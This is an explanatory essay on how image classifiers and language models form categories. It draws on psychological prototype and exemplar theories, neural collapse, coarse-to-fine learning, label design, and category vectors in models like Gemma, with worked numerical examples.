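# How Neural Classifiers and Language Models Form Categories, and How Those Categories Can Be Audited

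## What does it mean for a network to have a category?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how wrong each output is, and repeatedly shifting every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. When the examples are photographs with labels such as "cat" and "dog", the result is a classifier, a system that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. Language models, which train on text by predicting the next word, receive no such labels, yet words of similar meaning end up with similar internal encodings. In both cases, training produces boundaries between kinds of thing that no person has written down. Someone who wants to know what a hospital's network counts as a malignant mole, or what a website's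 filter counts as abuse, has to work out the boundary by experiment, because the program contains no definition to read.

*Categorization and Concepts*, a review chapter by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho on the psychology of how people sort things into kinds, distinguishes categories from concepts. A category is a set of things that go together, such as all the dogs in the world. A concept is what someone has in mind that picks out the set and lets them think about its members. A network's category is easy to define, since its "dog" category is the set of all inputs it labels "dog". Whether the network also has a concept of dogs depends on what a concept requires, and people have different views on that.

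### From a photograph to a label

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Without this function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The next layer does the same to the results with its own weights. The list of numbers a layer produces is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. These numbers can serve as coordinates, so every photograph has a position in a space with one dimension per number. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) describes the aim as placing similar things in neighbouring regions.

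The last layer turns the representation into scores. It has one set of weights for each category. To score a category, it multiplies each entry of the representation by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The scores can be any numbers, so a final step, softmax, converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit become 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

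Real representations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two so that it can be drawn. Suppose a network turns every photograph into a point (x, y) on a sheet of paper. The cat photographs scatter around their average, (1, 3), and the dog photographs around theirs, (3, 1). These averages are the class means. Suppose also that the last layer scores cat as x + 3y − 5 and dog as 3x + y − 5. The scores are equal when x = y, so that line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one category to the other. On the line, softmax gives each category a probability of one half. At the cat mean, cat scores 5 and dog scores 1, so softmax gives cat a probability of 0.98.

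That diagonal lies exactly halfway between the two class means, at right angles to the line joining them. Psychologists call this a minimal distance boundary, because it assigns each point to whichever mean is nearer. The scores above can produce this boundary. The squared distance from a point h to a mean m is |h|² − 2m·h + |m|², and |h|² is the same for every category, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest value of m·h − |m|²/2. This is a last-layer score with the class mean as its weights. Training may instead settle on a different straight line. Goldstone and colleagues note that when one category varies more than its neighbour, the most accurate boundary is a curve. The boundary is straight on the sheet, but the earlier layers fold and stretch the space of photographs, so the same boundary traced back to the pixels can be very contorted.

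Softmax can assign a probability near 1 to an input far from any photograph the network trained on. The point (10, 20) is one such input. Its scores are 65 for cat and 45 for dog, so its probability of cat differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. This happens because the probability depends on how far the cat score exceeds the dog score, not on how much the input resembles a cat.

### Definitions, prototypes and exemplars

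In the oldest account of human categories, a concept is a definition. In the strict form of this account, described by Medin and Schaffer (1978) in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, every natural concept has a set of features that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it. For example, being unmarried and being a man are each necessary for being a bachelor, and together they are sufficient. In the traditional account, people arrive at such definitions by abstraction, keeping what many examples share and dropping what varies among them.

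Definitions are hard to find. Wittgenstein's example is "game", which no one has defined in a way that includes Frisbee and roulette but excludes wars and debates. Even defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" includes the Pope. If definitions exist but differ from person to person, that would explain why people argue over whether a stroke is a disease. It explains much less well why the same people answer the same questions about category membership differently on different occasions, as the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg found.

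Definitions also have trouble with typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. Most people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they agree on such ratings quite reliably. It isn't obvious how a definition could account for this, since anything that meets a definition meets it fully. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that typicality comes from shared attributes. They had students list the attributes of 20 members of each of six superordinate categories (broader categories that contain narrower ones, as furniture contains chair). No category had more than one attribute that all 20 members shared. Instead, members had overlapping sets of attributes, and the more attributes a member shared with the others, the more typical people had rated it, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical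 vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people remain convinced a definition must exist because they think of the typical members when they hear the word.

The prototype account builds on these findings. A prototype is a summary of a category's typical member, and a person sorts a new thing by finding the prototype it most resembles. When the features are measurable quantities, the natural prototype is the average, and the rule is to assign the thing to the category with the nearest average. The last layer in the cat and dog example applies this rule. The closer a thing is to the prototype, the more typical it is, and unclear cases are about equally far from two prototypes. The best-known evidence comes from Posner and Keele, who invented patterns of nine dots and showed people only distorted copies. People later sorted the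 original patterns, which they had never seen, better than new distortions, as though they had extracted the average.

Medin and Schaffer argued that people could do all this without extracting anything. On their exemplar account, memory holds individual examples, a new item calls up the stored ones that are similar to it, and their categories decide the answer. An unseen original does well because every distortion that people studied was made from it, so it is close to many of them at once. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, writes the rule for items that are points in a space. Let d be the distance from the new item to a stored example. The example contributes a similarity of exp(−d), which is 1 when the two coincide and shrinks quickly as they move apart. Then

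S(A) = the sum of exp(−d) over all stored examples of category A

probability of A = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B)).

With more than two categories, the denominator adds up the sums for all of them, and an example that people saw more often counts for more. When d is the sum of the differences on each feature, exp(−d) is the product of one factor per feature, so a single large difference drives the product towards zero. Medin and Schaffer wanted this behaviour. For example, people don't mistake a mannequin for a human being, even though the two match on many features.

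### An item on which the two rules disagree

Put everything on a single line. Category A has examples at 1, 2 and 9, category B has examples at 6, 7 and 8, and a new item appears at 9. The mean of A is 4 and the mean of B is 7. The item is 5 away from the mean of A and 2 away from the mean of B, so the prototype rule gives B. For the exemplar rule, each stored example makes its own contribution:

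| Stored example | Category | Distance from 9 | exp(−distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | A | 7 | 0.0009 |
| 9 | A | 0 | 1.0000 |
| 6 | B | 3 | 0.0498 |
| 7 | B | 2 | 0.1353 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 0.3679 |

The sums are about 1.00 for A and 0.55 for B, so one remembered case outweighs three near neighbours and the exemplar rule gives A, with probability 0.64.

The rules also divide the line differently. The prototype rule has one boundary, at 5.5. The exemplar rule has two, at about 3.97 and 8.70, and assigns both ends of the line to A and the middle to B. The mean can be a poor guide to a category whose members form two separate groups. No member of A is near its mean of 4, so the exemplar rule places that point just inside B's region.

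The exemplar rule's result depends, though, on how steeply similarity falls with distance, which psychologists estimate from people's answers. If all the distances are shrunk to a tenth, the sums at 9 become 1.95 for A and 2.46 for B, so the exemplar rule now agrees with the prototype rule. When the slope is shallow enough, every stored example counts about equally.

Under the exemplar rule, sorting depends on the ratio of the sums, but Nosofsky proposes that typicality depends on the target category's sum alone. When the new item moves from 9 to 20, the probability of A stays at 0.64, while S(A) drops from 1.00 to about 0.00002. The item still goes to A, but it is a very poor example of A. The photograph at (10, 20) was also a very poor example of its assigned category, and its softmax probability did not show this.

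Nosofsky's reanalysis of an experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth is strong evidence that people don't classify by prototypes alone. People learned to sort descriptions of individuals into two clubs. Afterwards they were most confident in sorting the two prototypes, which they had never seen, but most confident of *recognising* certain descriptions that had come up often. If they had stored only prototypes, the prototypes should have seemed most familiar. The exemplar model, with one adjustable parameter, closely reproduced the order of both sets of ratings (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.94), though it badly underpredicted how familiar one odd item would seem. Stored examples are therefore enough to explain these data, but people may also keep summaries. More recently, *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, by Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel, found that a model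 of this kind also gave a good account of how novices learn to classify pictures of rocks, using categories made by geologists rather than psychologists.

Goldstone and colleagues suspect that experimenters in this literature tend to find the strategy they already favour because of the categories they choose to test. Those who favour rules tend to use categories built from rules, those who favour prototypes use distortions of a single pattern, and those who favour exemplars include exceptions that people have to memorise. Goldstone and colleagues conclude that people have several strategies and switch between them to suit the category. This seems right, and it means there is no single human standard to hold a network to. The paper also cautions that evidence can only support a stored representation together with a process that uses it, which applies to networks too. In the example above,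 both rules use the same six points on the line.

### Three things that "has the concept" can mean

Someone who says a network has the concept of a dog may mean that it correctly sorts dogs from other things, that it does so for the right reasons, or that it can use the category in further inference. Later sections test networks against each of these standards.

Correct sorting means agreeing with some standard, usually human labels, on cases not used in training. It is the easiest of the three to measure, but the result depends on which cases are tested. On the line above, the prototype and exemplar rules agree below 3.97 and between 5.5 and 8.7, so a test drawn only from those ranges would give both rules the same score.

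Sorting for the right reasons means basing the answer on the right properties. When psychologists described an animal that looks exactly like a raccoon but has the internal organs, parents and offspring of a skunk, adults often called it a skunk. A network that relied only on looks could match those adults on every ordinary photograph of either animal and still disagree with them about this one. People sometimes rely on the wrong properties too. Doctors diagnose skin disorders more accurately when a case resembles one they have seen before, even if the resemblance lies in features they know to be irrelevant. So an auditor who faults a network's reasons needs a standard for what the category *should* depend on, and the average person's behaviour may not provide one.

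Categories are useful because they support inference. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a dog can guess that it barks, eats dog food and probably belongs to somebody. Such guesses do not always follow appearances. In an experiment by the psychologist Susan Carey, children judged a toy monkey to be more similar to a human than a worm is, but when told that humans have spleens, they more readily concluded that the worm has one. An image classifier that outputs only a label gives an observer no such inferences to test, whereas a language model produces further sentences that may or may not follow from the label. Being good at sorting things does not guarantee being good at inference, because the two goals favour different groupings. Yamauchi and Markman found that people trying to predict the features of things form different categories from people trying to divide the same things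 into clearly separate groups.

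## How does training on labels produce categories?

Training a classifier usually means reducing its average cross-entropy loss over all the training photographs. The loss for one photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability that softmax gives to the correct category. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, a probability of 0.60 gives 0.51, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula has no term for fur, wheels or any other property that might define a category, so the network's categories must come from how reducing the loss changes its representations.

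### Pull and push

Write h for a photograph's representation just before the scores, w_k for the weight vector of category k, and p_k for the probability that the network gives to k. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the other way. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, write out the gradient with respect to h in the course of a study of networks that learn arithmetic. Reversed and rearranged, it becomes

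change in h ∝ (1 − p_correct) × w_correct − the sum of p_k × w_k over all wrong categories k

The term with w_correct pulls the representation towards the correct category's weight vector. Each of the other terms pushes it away from a wrong category's vector, in proportion to the probability the network assigns to that category. If the network gives a cat image a substantial probability of being a dog but almost none of being a truck, the dog term pushes the representation strongly and the truck term hardly at all.

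In the two-number network, the cat weights were (1, 3) and the dog weights (3, 1). A cat photograph at (2, 2.2) is just on the cat side of the diagonal. It scores 3.6 for cat and 3.2 for dog, which gives a cat probability of 0.60. Training changes its position by 0.40 × (1, 3) − 0.40 × (3, 1) = (−0.80, 0.80), directly away from the boundary. A cat photograph at the class mean, (1, 3), has a cat probability of 0.98, and its position changes by (−0.036, 0.036). Training therefore moves the ambiguous cat about 22 times as far as the typical one.

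Training can move a photograph's representation only by changing the weights in the earlier layers, which process every photograph. A change that moves the representation of one cat photograph therefore also moves those of other photographs with similar patterns of fur and ears, including ones the network has never processed. This is why the representation of a new cat photograph usually ends up near those of the cats in the training data. At the same time, training changes the last layer's weights, moving each category's weight vector towards the representations of its members and away from those of non-members, again in proportion to the error. Contrastive losses, which can work without category labels, similarly pull the representations of some pairs of examples together and push others apart.

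Training can go on reducing the loss long after the network classifies every training photograph correctly, because even a correct classification has some loss. For example, a cat photograph that the network labels "cat" with probability 0.98 still has a loss of about 0.02.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last layer during that extra training. They used three network designs and seven standard datasets, and found the same four changes, which they named neural collapse:

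- Variability collapse. The representations of all the training examples in a category shrink towards their class mean.
- Equal spacing. After one subtracts the overall average, the class means all have the same length, and every pair of them makes the same angle. That angle is as wide as the number of categories allows.
- Alignment. Each category's weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
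- Nearest-mean sorting. The classifier assigns an input to whichever category has the nearest class mean.

Assigning each input to the category with the nearest mean is the prototype rule. Long training leads the last layer to this rule, even though it could learn many other boundaries. But once variability within each category has collapsed, all the stored examples of cats lie at the cat mean, so the exemplar rule gives the same answers as the prototype rule if each category has the same number of examples.

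The size of the angle follows from a short calculation. Take K centred class means, scale them to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two. Because the means are centred and equally long, they add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. That squared length is K (each vector with itself) plus K(K − 1)c (each ordered pair). Setting the total to zero gives

c = −1/(K − 1)

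No arrangement can have a lower average cosine, because a squared length can't be negative. *ETFT*, a paper on labelling the regions of images, adds that the arrangement needs a representation with at least K − 1 dimensions. With three categories the cosine is −1/2, so the means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. With 1,000 categories the cosine is −1/999, or about −0.001, and the angle is 90.06 degrees, so the means are all almost exactly at right angles to one another.

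At full collapse, every pair of category means is the same distance apart, so a cat is as far from a dog as from a truck. For means of length 1, that distance is the square root of 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine between them, which comes to 1.73 for three categories and 1.41 for 1,000. The classifier also gives dog and truck exactly the same probability for any training image of a cat. Differences in typicality disappear too, so a scruffy cat half hidden by a sofa has the same representation as a typical one. Someone who inspected only the collapsed training examples would therefore see no sign that any of the categories are related.

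*The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) gives an argument for why examples of the same class shrink to a point. It uses a simplified model in which training can set each representation directly, as if the earlier layers could produce anything. The loss is the squared difference between the outputs and the labels, plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights and representations. Suppose two cats sit at 1 and 3 on a line, so their size penalty is 1 + 9 = 10. If both move to their average, 2, the penalty falls to 4 + 4 = 8. The error on the labels does not rise, because the scores are linear in the representations, so both cats now get the average of their old scores, and for two examples with the same label this average gives a total squared error no higher than before. The same holds for any number of cats in any number of dimensions, so the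 loss is lowest when all the cats share one representation.

### When collapse fails to appear, or fails to help

Real networks only approach this state. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as gradual, starting before the network reaches zero training error and tightening afterwards. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, confirmed collapse on training data, but when they trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on ten categories of small photographs, the representations of new photographs did not collapse. Those of new cats still scatter, and some fall near those of dogs. This fits the common observation that classifiers confuse related categories far more often than unrelated ones. The lack of collapse on new photographs may also explain why *Representations and generalization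 in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that evidence from deep networks, and from a brain region that supports object recognition, does not support the collapse hypothesis, though those networks may have trained for less time.

The usual result on equal spacing also assumes about the same number of examples in every category and enough dimensions to hold the arrangement. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) reviews theoretical work finding that, in some deep models with penalties on their weights, solutions that use fewer dimensions beat the collapsed one.

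Tan and colleagues' arithmetic task is the clearest case of categories that keep their relations. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to output their sum on a clock with 97 hours, so it has 97 balanced categories. Collapse would spread the category vectors over 96 dimensions at 90.6 degrees to one another. Instead they form a circle in two dimensions, with neighbours 3.7 degrees apart, and each number's neighbours are the numbers a fixed step away from it. Tan and colleagues explain this by comparing the two arrangements. Full separation gives a lower cross-entropy, but its advantage stays bounded as the number of categories K grows. The circle gives a lower weight penalty, and its advantage grows in proportion to K. Once the penalty is stronger than a threshold of order 1/K, the circle has the lower total loss. Their proof assumes some features of the trained network, but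 it seems right in general that training places categories equally far apart when the task has no structure that would allow a lower total loss.

Researchers disagree more about whether collapse is good for a classifier. Papyan and colleagues credited it with better performance on new data, robustness and interpretability. Hui and colleagues dispute the link to performance on new data, and one analysis in Alqithami's review finds that a network can collapse and still generalise poorly when the signal in the data is weak. In Alqithami's own experiments, adding a loss term that makes each category more compact, and adjusting its strength automatically, raised accuracy on a 100-category image task by about 1.7 percentage points. But the networks in his earlier tests got almost nothing right after an attacker changed each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps out of 255, which suggests that tight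 clusters of unaltered photographs are a poor guide to where a network will place slightly altered ones.

### Why broad categories come first

The resemblance between cats and dogs is among the first things a network learns, although collapse later erases it. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. Given an item's identity, it must output the item's properties. The paper's example items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the table below slightly extends its list of properties.

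| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with the properties that go along with it, and has a strength, s, calculated from the number of properties the items share. An item shares three properties with itself, two with the other item of its kind, and one with each item of the other kind. In the contrast between animals and plants, animals score +1 and plants −1. The canary's total is then 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and s is the square root of that total, 1.73. For the contrast between canary and salmon, and for the one between oak and rose, the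 total is 3 − 2 = 1, so s is 1. The mode for what all four items have in common has a total of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so s is 2.65.

Now follow one mode through training. Let u and v be the amounts of it that the two weight layers carry, so that the network as a whole expresses it with strength a = uv, and the remaining error is s − a. Gradient descent changes each layer in proportion to the error times the other layer's amount:

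du/dt = v(s − a) and dv/dt = u(s − a)

If both layers start at the same small value, these combine into

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. With a₀ for the starting strength,

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

While a is small, it grows like e^(2st), so stronger modes grow faster. The network has learned half of a mode at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). For a₀ = 0.001, that time is 1.49 for what all the items share, 2.15 for the distinction between animals and plants, and 3.45 for the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose. The network learns broad distinctions first because more properties vary together along them.

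With only one layer of weights, the equation is da/dt = s − a, and every mode reaches its halfway point at the same time, t = 0.69. The order comes from multiplying two layers together, because how fast each layer's weights grow depends on the size of the other's.

Between the two transitions, the network characteristically overestimates the salmon's ability to fly. At time 2.5, it has learned 77% of the animal–plant contrast but only 13% of the canary–salmon contrast. Summing the modes gives a "can fly" output of 0.51 for the canary and 0.38 for the salmon, though the salmon's correct value is 0. The salmon's output later falls back towards 0. Saxe and colleagues link such errors to the firm but false beliefs children hold at certain stages of development. The single-layer network never makes this error because its modes all grow in step, so the contributions to the salmon's output cancel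 throughout training.

An image classifier's labels, unlike this network's, are not lists of properties, so the label "cat" has no more in common with "dog" than with "truck". Any similarity among its categories has to come from the photographs, whereas Saxe and colleagues assume inputs that barely resemble one another. Their result therefore explains coarse-to-fine learning in principle, but the evidence that real classifiers learn this way comes from experiments.

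In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, using only its 1,000 fine category labels. These categories have places in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific. The researchers sorted them into three broad groups of 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and counted an answer as broadly correct if it fell in the right group. Mistaking a beagle for a tabby, for example, would be wrong on the fine label but right on the broad one. Because a broad test is easier to pass by luck, they also made three random groups of the same sizes for comparison.

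ResNet-50, a widely used network, took 6 passes through the data to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the real groups and 64 passes on the random groups. Its final accuracy was 97.7% on the real groups, 87.6% on the random groups and 79% on the fine labels. The comparison between real and random groups is convincing because both have the same chance level and differ only in whether their members belong together. The same pattern appeared in a smaller image dataset and in a text dataset, although the text network had already trained on a large body of other writing and may have learned the broad groups from it.

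Malashin and colleagues suggest that related categories share features, so training updates the detectors of those features more often. Their tests did not support two rival explanations. A small classifier trained on the early layers recognised broad categories less well than one trained on the late layers, which is evidence against the idea that these categories need only simple features. The tests also found that broad categories did not depend less on fine visual detail early in training.

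The experiments also tie coarse-to-fine learning to collapse. Within about 5 training passes, distances between categories in the network's representations came to correlate with distances in WordNet. The correlation peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. In a separate run long enough to produce collapse, three of its four properties appeared earlier for the broad groups than for the fine categories. A classifier seems to separate large clusters, divide them into smaller ones, and then gradually lose the traces of the large clusters. If so, how much of the hierarchy an investigator finds depends partly on when training stopped.

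### How the choice of labels shapes the result

The final arrangement doesn't reflect which categories are alike, partly because of how people write the labels. The usual format, called one-hot, gives each category a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere: cat is (1, 0, 0), dog is (0, 1, 0) and truck is (0, 0, 1). Every pair is equally far apart, so cat is no closer to dog than to truck. Subtracting the average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), from each label gives three vectors with a cosine of −1/2 between any two, which form the same triangle as in neural collapse.

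Massion and colleagues asked which parts of collapse still occur with other label formats. In their simplified model, variability collapse occurs whatever the format. The alignment between weight vectors and class means depends on the format, because rotating all the label vectors rotates the weights but not the means. It is not known which formats produce equal spacing, but they conjecture that only shifted and rescaled versions of the one-hot arrangement do. They analysed idealised solutions and trained no networks, but their results suggest that the tight clusters come from classification itself, while the equal distances come partly from a label format in which every mistake counts equally.

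The number of categories matters too. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on the same million or so ImageNet photographs with 2 to 64 labels, and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000. To make the coarse labels, they took the representations of an existing network and found the direction along which the photographs varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along that direction gave two categories, and splitting them along further directions gave four, eight and so on. An eight-way label carries at most 3 bits of information about a photograph, compared with about 10 for a thousand-way label.

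Mehta and Bonner then checked how well each network's similarities matched people's. The human data came from about 4.7 million judgments covering 1,854 kinds of object. In each judgment, a person looked at three objects and picked the one that belonged least. For every pair of objects, Mehta and Bonner computed how different the two were in the network and how different they were for people, then correlated the two rankings. A network trained on eight labels derived from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, matched people better than the 1,000-label network did, both overall and for 82% of the individual objects. It also beat every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. Coarse networks trained on only 10,000 photographs still did better than a 1,000-label network trained on the full set.

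The eight labels may carry over information that CLIP had already learned, and Mehta and Bonner concede that the bit count limits the label but not the knowledge that went into choosing it. But labels made by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also beat the 1,000 labels on human similarity, though by a smaller margin than the CLIP labels did. The choice of coarse labels also matters. Categories made by cutting up raw pixel values matched brain activity poorly, and categories from WordNet beat the 1,000 labels on human similarity only when there were at least 10 of them.

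There is also support for training on narrower labels than the task requires. The researchers who first matched dermatologists at telling benign from malignant skin lesions trained their network on much more specific disease labels. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) tested when this helps. They trained small networks for a two-way task, such as animals against vehicles, using either the two broad labels or eight narrower ones, whose probabilities they added up at the end. The narrow labels improved accuracy when there were few training examples relative to the number of weights. With more data or smaller networks, the broad labels did better.

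The loss for fine labels, such as "cat", equals the loss for broad labels, such as "animal", plus a term for telling apart the classes within the broad label. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog, 0.1 for truck and 0.1 for car. The fine loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The probability of "animal" is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the broad loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. The remaining 0.47 is −ln(0.5/0.8), the penalty for not fully separating cats from dogs. Broad training leaves out this term, so it does not reward separating cats from dogs.

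Whether fine labels help depends on whether the boundary between cats and dogs is useful for the broad task. It isn't useful for separating animals from vehicles, and on that task fine labels never helped a network with 30 hidden units, whatever the amount of data. When Pirovano and colleagues grouped cats with trucks and dogs with cars, the network had to separate cats from dogs anyway, and fine labels helped at every size of dataset. They confirmed the pattern on artificial data, points on concentric circles, where they could set the overlap between the two tasks exactly. The pattern was less simple in larger networks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, showed a further reversal at very high ratios of weights to data, which the paper does not explain.

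I don't think the two studies' results conflict, because they measure different things. Pirovano and colleagues score the accuracy of a broad classification, and Mehta and Bonner score the resemblance between a network's similarities and people's. Mehta and Bonner also found that accuracy and resemblance varied separately across their networks. The studies even tend to agree on natural groupings, since Pirovano and colleagues find fine labels useless for separating animals from vehicles. They are harder to reconcile when data is scarce, because fine labels can then improve accuracy, while Mehta and Bonner find that coarse labels bring similarities closer to people's. Mehta and Bonner measured each network's accuracy only on the labels it had trained on, and Pirovano and colleagues did not measure resemblance to people. Scoring fine-trained and coarse-trained networks on both measures, with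 one shared broad task for accuracy, would show whether a designer has to choose between accuracy and resemblance.

### Stretching near a boundary

Collapse describes where the training examples end up, but training also changes the space between the clusters. In a similar effect that psychologists call categorical perception, people find it easier to tell apart two similar things on either side of a category boundary than two equally similar things within one category. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows why cross-entropy training should produce the same pattern in a network.

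Their argument starts from noise. If the activity in a network is slightly noisy, it will sometimes confuse two nearby inputs. Confusing two typical cats does no harm, but confusing an ambiguous cat with an ambiguous dog changes the answer. Reducing the average cross-entropy amounts to preserving as much information as possible about the category, and so the best representation keeps inputs furthest apart where the category is changing fastest. For two categories along a single line, with p(x) the probability that an input at x is a cat and p′(x) its slope, the measure of how fast the category changes is

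F(x) = p′(x)² / (p(x)(1 − p(x)))

If the softmax probabilities in the cat and dog example match the true ones, F is proportional to p(1 − p) along the line between the two class means. This product is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.018 at the cat mean, a ratio of 14. Distances scale with the square root of F, so at a constant noise level the best representation stretches the region around the boundary about 3.8 times as much as the region around a typical cat. The gradient also contributes to this stretching, because it moves ambiguous examples the most.

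The stretching does not always peak exactly at the boundary. Suppose cats follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and dogs follow one centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary that lies between the two averages is at 1.66, but F is largest at about 1.89, on the side of the dogs, which vary more. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that these shifts are typically small. In networks trained on artificial bell-curve data and on handwritten digits, they found that the stretching closely followed F and largely lined up with the boundaries.

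The theory describes a network adapted to the whole distribution of inputs, with little noise or very many units. It also assumes that the categories overlap, so that some inputs are truly ambiguous. There may be no such inputs between cats and trucks. The average loss then includes nothing from the gap between them, so it doesn't determine where in the gap the classifier switches from one answer to the other.

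## How do language models form categories without labels?

A language model learns from ordinary text. At each position, it takes in the words so far and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training lowers the cross-entropy on the word that actually comes next. For simplicity, "word" here means a token, which can be part of a word. The last layer works like a photograph classifier's, but with one weight vector per word instead of one per category. This vector is called the word's unembedding, or output vector. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, has about 256,000 of them. Its vocabulary includes "bird", but no label in its training marks "robin" as a kind of bird.

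### Words that keep the same company

Suppose the training text consists of 80 sentences, 20 of them beginning with each of the phrases below, and that these are the words that come next:

| Text so far | ate | died | flew | swam | stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robin | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| The sparrow | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| The trout | 5 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| The chair | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 17 |

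We can measure how much two rows agree by adding up the smaller of the two counts in each column. Robin and sparrow share 5 + 5 + 7 + 1 + 1 = 19 of their 20 next words. Trout shares 12 with each bird, and chair shares at most 4 with any other row. Merging the most similar rows first would therefore produce a group of birds, then a group of animals when trout joins, without using the labels "bird" or "animal".

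Training turns this agreement into nearness by the same pull and push as in a photograph classifier, with words in place of categories. Here h is the representation of "The robin", and w_k and p_k are the output vector and the probability of word k. If q_k is the fraction of the 20 sentences in which word k came next, the average over all of them is

average change in h ∝ the sum of (q_k − p_k) × w_k over all words k

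The pull stops when the model's probabilities match the fractions. The fractions for the sparrow are almost the same, so training moves both phrases towards almost the same probabilities. If the output vectors point in enough different directions, only one representation can produce a given set of probabilities, so the two phrases get almost the same representation. The output vectors of "robin" and "sparrow" also end up close together, because training moves each word's output vector towards the representations of the texts that word follows, and the two words follow similar texts.

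### A category as a vector

The representations of animal words can lie close together without the model having a representation of "animal" itself. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose that a category is a vector defined by its effect. Adding the animal vector to the representation of the text so far must make an animal word more likely to come next, without changing the relative odds of different animal words or anything else that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French.

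Adding a vector v to h changes each word's score by the dot product of v with that word's output vector, so the odds between robin and trout stay the same only if both words have the same dot product with v. Park and colleagues prove that if a perfect animal vector exists, every animal word has the same dot product with it, and every other word has a dot product of zero once the origin is chosen correctly. They choose the vector's length so that the shared dot product equals the square of that length.

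In a two-dimensional example, robin and sparrow have the output vector (1, 1), trout has (1, −1) and chair has (0, 0). The animal vector, (1, 0), has a dot product of 1 with each animal and 0 with chair. If all four words are equally likely after a text, adding this vector raises the probability of each animal from 0.25 to 0.30 and lowers that of chair to 0.11. Adding the bird vector, (1, 1), instead raises robin and sparrow to 0.44 each and lowers trout and chair to 0.06 each.

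The bird vector is the animal vector plus (0, 1), which is at right angles to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that the same holds for any narrower category inside a broader one, provided both vectors exist. This follows from the definition, because a push towards "animal" must not also favour birds over fish. The vectors for sibling categories, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, are the corners of a shape. For what Park and colleagues call natural categories, this shape is a simplex, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Neural collapse also ends in a simplex, but with all its sides equal, which this theory does not require.

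### Testing the vectors on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested these claims on Gemma 2B and Meta's larger LLaMA-3-8B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They first whitened the output vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction across the whole vocabulary. Then they estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the remaining 30%. The dot product of a word's output vector with the category's vector, divided by the squared length of the category's vector, should be 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most noun categories in Gemma, held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the words, held-out members also scored about 0.

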